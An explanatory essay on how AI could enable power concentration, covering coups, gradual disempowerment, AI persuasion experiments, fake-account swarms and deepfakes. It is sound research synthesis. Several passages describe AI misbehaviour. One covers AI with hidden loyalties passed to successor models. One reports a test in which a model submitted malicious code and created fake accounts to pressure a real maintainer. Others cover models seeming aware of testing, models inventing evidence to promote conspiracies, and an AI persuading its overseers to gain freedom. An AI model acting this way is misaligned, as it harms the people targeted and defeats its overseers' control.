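Other countries create a problem that domestic surveillance cannot solve. According to Caplan, if a totalitarian state stays open to the world, its future leaders can see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and they lose faith in the system. But if it shuts itself off, as North Korea has, it stops learning from others and falls behind until a rival can defeat it. Comparison with other countries is less damaging to ordinary authoritarian governments because their people live reasonably well.

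AI might weaken one side of this dilemma. Caplan assumed that a closed tyranny would stagnate, but an AI that could do scientific research might supply the new ideas that the country no longer got from abroad. Beraja and colleagues found a modest effect in this direction in China, where repression encouraged innovation. Firms that won facial-recognition contracts from police in places with recent unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including software for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. But China trades with the whole world and its engineers read foreign research, so the result is weak evidence about a country that has cut itself off.

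The exports may matter too, because they make surveillance tools available to other governments. Caplan thought totalitarianism would be more stable if only a few countries existed and all of them were totalitarian, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because none would make the others look bad. He thought it would be most stable under a single world government, which could stagnate forever without falling behind anyone. In a 2005 Econlib post about the chapter, he wrote that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government".

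Caplan also estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his argument depends on whether rival states survive. Cheap genetic screening for personality, one of the technologies that worried him most, raised the estimate only to 10%, even with extensive government control over it.

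Caplan's 2008 estimates rest partly on a judgement about AI. In a 2006 paper that Caplan cites, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might allow one country to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would let other countries copy the breakthrough before its inventor could reorganise the world. If AI gave one country a lead that others could not close in time, his 0.1% estimate would no longer apply.

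## Could a few people use AI to seize power, with or without surveillance?

A few people could plausibly use AI to seize power, but only if AI already did much of the work of an army, a government or a leading AI company, and they could command it without anyone else's agreement. Surveillance and propaganda would help them, but specialists in power concentration worry more about the loss of an older protection, which is that orders fail if enough people refuse to carry them out. Such refusals in Leipzig in 1989 helped end a dictatorship, and they can also prevent one from starting.

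### Why rulers need other people

Suppose a president loses an election and decides to stay in office. Officials have to set aside the vote count, police have to clear the streets, and soldiers have to keep the winner out of the building. If enough of them simply call in sick, the attempt will probably fail. The president can try to win them over beforehand, but anyone the president approaches may reveal the plan.

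80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar, points out that large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Coups can need far fewer people, though they almost never happen in mature democracies. In several coups, a few battalions took a country, but they still had to persuade the rest of the army not to intervene.

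*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

AI would remove these checks if it did the work of soldiers and officials and also obeyed whoever was in charge. But an army of machines that refused illegal orders might be harder to misuse than a human army, since nobody could sway it with bribes or threats to family. The risk therefore depends largely on whom the AI obeys and who can change that.

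A ruler can use surveillance to find officers who would refuse orders, and propaganda to try to change their minds. If machines do the officers' jobs, the ruler needs neither. 80,000 Hours groups secrecy, manipulation and biased AI advice under "epistemic interference". It thinks this probably would not lead to extreme power concentration by itself, but could stop people from noticing what was happening or organising against it.

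### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The best-known work on the subject is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They identify three dangers.

The first is AI that is loyal to a leader instead of the law. People could build it without planning a coup. A defence minister may just want systems that follow orders quickly, and the flaw might go unnoticed until somebody gives an order that a human officer would have refused.

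AI could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to work for its owner while secretly serving someone else. It might serve a company executive who holds no public office, an official or a foreign government. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Auditors might struggle to find it, especially if the company they were inspecting had much better AI than they did.

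The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. AI companies already use some models they have not released. If AI takes over AI research, the leading company's systems might improve so fast that its rivals fall further behind every month. A handful of people could then have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, lawyers and hackers, while everyone who might oppose them would have only weaker systems.

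No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for these dangers rests on reasoning about future AI and on past coups. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-driven power concentration. Hadshar and Finnveden both co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, while Finnveden co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent authors.

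The plotters would also have to decide whether to trust their AI. A comment on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who relied on AI to seize power could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of this might deter people from trying. But it would mostly deter careful people, leaving those who worried least about losing control.

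Taking over one government would still leave other countries as obstacles. 80,000 Hours also considers an economic route, in which one country or company grows until it is richer than the rest of the world combined. By a rough calculation, if a country with a quarter of the world's income grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would take about 25 years to reach 99% of the total. A company that began with 1% would take about 40 years at the same rates. The country would need to keep its advantage all that time, while its rivals tried to copy the technology, steal it or go to war over it. Faster growth would reduce the time needed, but 30% is already far beyond anything a large economy has sustained.

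### States that stop needing their citizens

People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Workers pay taxes, so governments have a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Armies need motivated recruits, which has historically given states a reason to extend political rights. This dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive to their people.

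AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue may come from the companies that own it. If it does the work of the police and army, the government has less reason to worry about mutiny or revolt. And if it drafts and interprets the law, citizens and even politicians may no longer understand the rules well enough to challenge them. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

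The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less tax and can use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Countries that are already democratic might likewise keep their institutions after AI takes over most of the work.

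Pensioners are another reason to doubt the argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments look after them rather well, because they vote. A defender could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect pensions too. Nobody knows how a government would treat its voters if it needed hardly any of them for anything but their votes, since no such country has existed.

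People would presumably notice some of this and object. Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's accumulative account show societies sliding towards disaster, with each harm making the next one worse, without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have gone on strike, formed parties and changed the law in response to new technology.

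This criticism is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still. That explains why resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that nobody would resist, and Jedlička is right that a serious conflict could send events in a completely different direction.

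Resistance might not make things safer, either. Jedlička compares reactions to AI with a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone thinks their rivals are about to use AI to take control, some may try to do it first.

### The villain, the means and the warning signs

The public and the specialists agree more about who might use AI to seize power than about how. Surveys rarely ask people to describe a whole scenario, so the column on the public's view combines the fears people express about surveillance.

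| | The public's surveillance scenario | An AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villain | A government or large company | A political leader, company executives or a foreign power | Possibly nobody |
| The means | Watching and frightening people | Replacing people who could refuse orders | Replacing people the state depends on |
| The speed | Control tightens over years | The coup could be sudden, but the automation comes first | Years or decades |
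| Warning signs | More cameras, censorship and arrests | One person commands military AI, or a few people keep the best systems to themselves | Less tax comes from workers, and elections change less |
| In a democracy? | Yes, if the government escapes the voters' control | Yes, though such coups have been very rare | Yes, and elections might continue |

Someone who fears only surveillance could miss other ways for a few people to seize power with AI. If a country banned facial recognition but in the same year gave one office sole command of its armed drones, that person would think the country had become safer. Americans in the Clearer Thinking study worried less about concentrated power than about authoritarian control.

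Surveillance and manipulation still appear in the specialists' stories. 80,000 Hours imagines a US company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. The government puts American AI development under a secret council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take control of the council by force, but they don't need to because everyone else relies on their systems for advice. Apex has no secret police in this story, and it can manipulate people because it already supplies the AI that the government runs on.

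### Will institutions adopt AI too slowly?

All these stories require institutions to give AI a lot of work, and some critics expect that to take decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential version of this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they think organisations will still have to build useful products, learn to trust them and rearrange their work around them, however quickly the underlying AI improves.

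Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric machinery had still done little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Early adoption of AI also looked slow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. If they are right, governments will have years to decide who may give orders to AI before it can replace their staff.

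The 2024 figures are old, but the general point doesn't depend on them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a big jump in what AI can do should not change anyone's mind, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. For example, even a brilliant AI administrator can't run a ministry until somebody gives it the authority.

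However, *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI, because it involves classified systems and would need a separate analysis. This is a very large omission when the question is about coups. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate defence because they fear that rival countries will do it first. Most factories face no such pressure, and a government that does may not wait for the usual years of testing.

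In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They are discussing dangers such as cyberattacks, and the point applies only partly to coups. Plotters with better AI could use it immediately, but they couldn't command an automated army until the army had automated its forces. Slow adoption therefore protects well against leaders who misuse their own forces, but less well against outsiders with exclusive access to powerful AI.

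The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* disputes the historical comparison itself. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair but limited point. A slow start is compatible with either view, so slow adoption so far gives neither side much evidence about the later stages.

The two sides disagree less about power concentration than about rogue AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, mass surveillance and authoritarianism among AI's serious risks, though they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI, which is reassuring if the worry is an AI pursuing its own aims, but much less so if the worry is a general using an obedient AI to seize power.

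### Rival companies, courts and open models

Another objection is that nobody will get far enough ahead in AI to seize power. Several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and most people in power would lose from someone else's coup. Bales assumes in his threat model that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, and notes that other countries and corporations restrained even the United States after the Cold War. He still thinks that people who worry about AI takeover should take extreme power concentration seriously too.

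Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, support this objection. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced AI. A newspaper, a court or an opposition party could therefore examine the government's decisions with AI almost as good as the government's own. This is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan favour open models and several competing regulators over rules that leave powerful AI in a few hands.

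But having a similar model doesn't give people similar power. A government with enough computers could run a million copies while its critics ran a thousand, and downloading a model wouldn't give the critics control of any drones. A gap of a few months might also matter more if AI made research much faster. Open models also weaken one protection against surveillance, because a government that Anthropic refused to supply could download a model from somebody else.

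The worried side's best evidence is current AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading American AI company would have an effective workforce of tens and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code, although people still directed and reviewed much of the work. These companies may therefore be among the first places where a few people can do a great deal without needing the help of many colleagues, some of whom might have objected or gone to the press. Writing code is still very different from commanding a regiment or running a tax office, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it takes decades to get from one to the other.

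Courts and legislatures can act long before a coup by deciding who may control military AI or by requiring outside inspections. They would be less useful during a coup, because judges need other people to enforce their rulings. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows ordinary checks at work, with a company refusing the Pentagon and judges reviewing the Pentagon's response. It also shows how those checks might fail, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying example of government control over AI.

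AI companies need watching too. In June 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would give less effective help with some kinds of AI research, without switching to another model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were outraged, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Public pressure worked quickly, but the researchers knew about the policy because Anthropic had announced it.

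## Can AI persuade whole populations?

AI can change people's political opinions in a short conversation, and in writing it does this better than expert human persuaders. But nobody has shown that it can shift the opinions of a whole population. In the most realistic test so far, an assistant quietly argued against its users' views on one issue for eight weeks, and shifted those views by about one point on a 100-point scale.

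In the usual manipulation scenario, somebody controls a popular chatbot. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was too clumsy to fool many people, but a subtler owner could have the chatbot argue with reasons and evidence, deceive people with invented evidence, tailor its message to what it knows about each person, or drop small remarks into months of everyday conversation. Researchers have now tested all four methods. Their results are a better guide than intuition, because most people overestimate how easily others are fooled.

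### What one conversation can do

Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a new tax at 40 out of 100. She discusses it for nine minutes with a chatbot that is trying to change her mind, then rates it at 50. That ten-point shift is roughly the average effect in the largest experiments. An average shift of ten points doesn't mean that one voter in ten changes sides, because some people don't move at all, and someone who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

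*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the biggest study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. To find out what makes a chatbot persuasive, they varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

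Size helped less than one might expect. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points further, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So an AI company can't keep persuasive AI to itself just by keeping its biggest model private.

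The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. These chatbots moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling chatbots to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

The models' claims were often inaccurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation.

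The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said that a chatbot told to produce enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

### Presidents are harder to sell than policies

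People rarely think about many of the 707 issues, and their opinions of a presidential candidate may be harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested this with more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, and chatbots there moved opposition voters by about ten points.

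The American effect was small, but the larger of the two shifts was about four times what researchers had measured for ordinary political adverts. It came mostly from people warming slightly to a candidate they opposed, and according to Science News it seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that the chatbots were more persuasive when they talked about policies than about the candidates' personalities. In Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double figures. This fits the idea that AI persuades people most easily when they haven't made up their minds.

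### Better than a champion debater

The models in these experiments are now old. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against skilled persuaders, the best of whom could win £1,000. The 56 debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had paid time to research them. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

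| Persuader | Average movement on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a contest with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% came to support it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of humans.

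The AI's main advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI had not discovered an irresistible argument, and its advantage might be smaller in a spoken conversation, where it could talk only as fast as people can listen.

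AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second experiment, talking to the chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

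The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Giving information about the issue, for instance, was among the best ways to change people's minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A party could therefore gain from using AI to get its own supporters to act, even if it converted nobody. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the experiments don't show that a chatbot could get the same people to join a march or storm a parliament.

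### Lies and corrections

AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, answering each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence. The researchers added correction files to the study's public data in September 2026, and the main analyses now cover 2,044 people, so the exact figures may have changed.

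A larger team that included all three researchers then tested whether AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference could easily be due to chance, so truth had no clear advantage on average. However, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% of whom moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

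One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after a second conversation explained which claims had been false. Across the first experiment, these corrections left people believing their conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. But the corrections came immediately and began by telling people that the AI had misled them, which a government running a propaganda campaign would be unlikely to do.

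People are also bad at noticing when an AI is lying to them. Participants the AI argued *into* a conspiracy theory rated its arguments more highly than those it argued out of one, and their trust in AI rose more. In the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments helped a good deal. The model then raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. These safeguards work well against a stranger who misuses a company's chatbot, but they give no protection against the company itself or a government that runs its own model, because whoever writes the instructions can remove the safeguards.

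### Does it help to know the target?

Microtargeting, or tailoring messages to each voter, has so far added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, though many people still imagine manipulation this way, in the style of Cambridge Analytica. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the AI personal information made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, even though the information could include a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

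How much personalization adds to persuasion is still an open question. Salvi and colleagues note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that microtargeting has worked in a variety of settings and that most scholars think it can persuade. An assistant could also learn much more than a few facts about someone from years of their questions about money, illness and marriage. The effect of personalization may be small partly because any conversation is already somewhat personal. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot with no profile of a person can still answer the objection they have just made.

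### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

People in these experiments knew they were being paid to discuss a political topic. To see what happens in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and an app. More than 3,000 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. Those who already had a favourite AI could carry their preferences over.

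The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks, from August to late September 2026. One version was instructed to look for chances to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs, and at most once per conversation. Other people got a normal assistant. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

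Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved them 0.49. The researchers estimate that in a referendum on the question, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one, too little to distinguish from no effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The biased assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen at least one mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of users still never encountered the argument. They had chosen basic income because it is relevant to work and money, which people ask about quite often. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

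Frequency does not explain everything, though. Users whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a debate. The sentences about basic income typically totalled 54 words in a conversation with passing mentions, compared with 212 in the open debate.

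Users were also slightly more likely to think that the biased assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences suggest that a company that pushed harder would persuade more people in each conversation but also lose more customers.

This is strong evidence that the owner of a chatbot could not easily change public opinion in a country without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence about what a determined owner could do over several years. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, and did not train it to persuade. They pushed one opinion, while an owner could slant every answer about politics, health and history in the same direction. That might have a larger effect, but it would also give outsiders more slanted answers to find. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether the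 answers have changed.

### From one person to an electorate

Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to spend ten minutes with its chatbot, and the chatbot moves each of them ten points. Averaged over all voters, the shift is half a point. If two-thirds of that fades within a month, less than 0.2 points remain. The campaign could keep more of the effect by holding the conversations in the last week before the vote, but its main difficulty would still be getting people to talk to the chatbot.

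Few people seek out such conversations. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. People who talk to a chatbot about politics are likely to be unusually interested in politics, and their opinions are often the hardest to change.

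Campaigns would also answer each other. A voter may hear from both a Harris chatbot and a Trump chatbot, and in Lin's experiment each pulled the other side's voters towards the middle. If both parties had equally good AI and reached equally many people, much of the effect would cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that relying on AI in this way would give its suppliers a lot of power. If every campaign used the same few models, the companies behind them could decide which positions the models argue for.

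The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the movement remained after a month. Five to ten months after testing AI against debaters and canvassers, the researchers followed up with 2,782 of their participants. The AI's effect on these people had shrunk from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be no effect at all. It is a little surprising that a few minutes of chat had any effect after so long, but 1.9 points is far from a permanent change in what someone believes.

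These limits on persuasion depend on people living in a fairly free country. A dictator could require people to use the state's assistant for schoolwork, job applications and medical advice, ban the others, and repeat the message before its effect faded, with no rival campaign to answer it. None of the experiments tested anything like this. People with no other source might believe more of what they hear, or they might learn to ignore the assistant whenever it mentioned the government. The manipulation scenario therefore looks much more plausible after somebody has taken control of a country than as a way of taking control.

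### Fake crowds

In all these experiments, one AI talks to one person. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that many AIs acting together are a greater danger. The 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, as well as Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who both worked on the conspiracy experiments.

A swarm here means a large set of AI-controlled accounts that work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Each account keeps its own identity and a record of its past messages. The accounts vary their tone and content, adjust to how people react, and can operate on several platforms at once. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to detect.

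A swarm of AI-run accounts can sway people without winning an argument, because people form opinions partly from what others around them seem to think. In a local online group with 300 members, for example, one operator might control 40 of the accounts. For a year these accounts chat about dogs and parking, then they gradually start posting doubts that the council counts votes honestly. None makes a good case, but a member who reads the group every day may conclude that many neighbours have come to this view independently.

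This answers part of the objection about scale. Nobody has to agree to a nine-minute debate, because the members are already reading the group. If the accounts are there every day, the effect of a single conversation doesn't have to last for months. A swarm could also work without changing anyone's mind. Thousands of accounts could harass a journalist until she stopped writing, or flood the web with false articles so that future AI models learn from them. Schroeder and colleagues cite a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which spreads copies of articles across hundreds of sites that hardly any humans visit, apparently so that programs collecting text for training AI will pick them up.

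Still, the argument is mostly a forecast. The best-studied older campaign, which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slowness of running such accounts by hand. That would produce many more posts, and more believable ones, but people outside the 1% still might not see them. The article reports no experiment in which a swarm changed a real community's opinions, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe are conditional.

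Schroeder and colleagues suggest that social media companies look for accounts that behave in a suspiciously coordinated way, which avoids having to decide whether each post is true. But companies may be slow to remove fake users who make their sites look busy. Some people might leave public sites for small private groups, which would be harder for a swarm to infiltrate. Exposing a swarm could also do harm if people concluded that every stranger online was fake and stopped trusting anyone.

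### When the AI has its own aims

In the misalignment version of the scenario, an AI that wanted more freedom might get it by persuading a dozen engineers, or the person who checks its work, rather than a whole population.

An AI model also used fake accounts in a small real case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. The institute says no harm resulted.

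*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

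The test shows that a model can use a fake crowd to pursue a goal, but not that the model was seeking power or could have fooled many people. One maintainer is an easier target than a country, because a few invented users can look like a large share of the people who care about a small software project.

### Is persuasion a severe risk?

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers serious enough to justify special tests or a delayed release. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) compared the early ones in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously, but only some frameworks covered persuasion. Raman and colleagues thought the focus on sudden disasters left out slower harms, such as the decay of democratic norms.

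The main documents then diverged during 2025. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability, but the April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. The new framework concentrates on harms that are, among other things, measurable and either sudden or impossible to remedy, and a gradual change in public opinion does not fit that description well.

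Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to its framework. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. An assistant that shifted its users' views by one point would presumably not meet this high bar, but one that could reliably talk officials into dangerous decisions might.

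The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess for their most advanced models, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its definition of manipulation includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations as well as those of important decision-makers. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it, thereby committing to assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

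## Can deepfakes and AI-made text destroy shared truth?

Deepfakes fool many people and can help liars escape blame, but nobody has shown that they make people give up on telling true from false. In recent tests, people missed about half of the best fake videos but still believed most of the genuine ones. There is much better evidence about whether deepfakes fool people than about whether they cause a collapse of trust, because a researcher can test in ten minutes whether someone recognises a fake, while a society might take years to lose its trust in evidence.

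Suppose a video appears to show a mayor taking a bribe. If the video is fake, voters may believe it. If it is genuine, they may believe the mayor's claim that it is fake. After enough videos like this, they may stop trying to find out which are real. Only this last reaction is the information collapse that people fear, because voters who have been fooled can still change their minds when better evidence turns up, but voters who have given up won't look at it.

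### Can people spot a fake?

On average, people are little better than chance at telling deepfakes and AI-made text from the real thing. *As good as chance*, a review of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, puts their overall accuracy at 55.5%, with a margin of error wide enough that the true average could be no better than guessing (50%). People did best with audio (62%), followed by video (57%), images (53%) and text (52%). In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found almost the same accuracy, 56.1%, across 36 studies of still faces, though in their analysis it was reliably above chance.

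Accuracy varies widely around these averages, depending mostly on which fakes researchers choose. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult pictures, and its 165 users got 54% right. But *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) found that the 1,664 people who took its online quiz averaged 85% on portraits, some of them made with ChatGPT. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five image generators and found that the more advanced generators did not consistently fool more people. Still, a forger can make fifty pictures and publish only the best one, so the difficult tests are probably closer to what a careful liar would use.

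Cloned voices are already good enough for fraud. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. Listeners who heard a real person and then that person's clone thought they were the same speaker about 80% of the time. Another group, asked whether each voice was real, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners called clones human 58% of the time and real people human 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. These listeners didn't know the speakers. People might be better at detecting a clone of a relative's voice, or worse if the relative seemed to be crying on a bad phone line.

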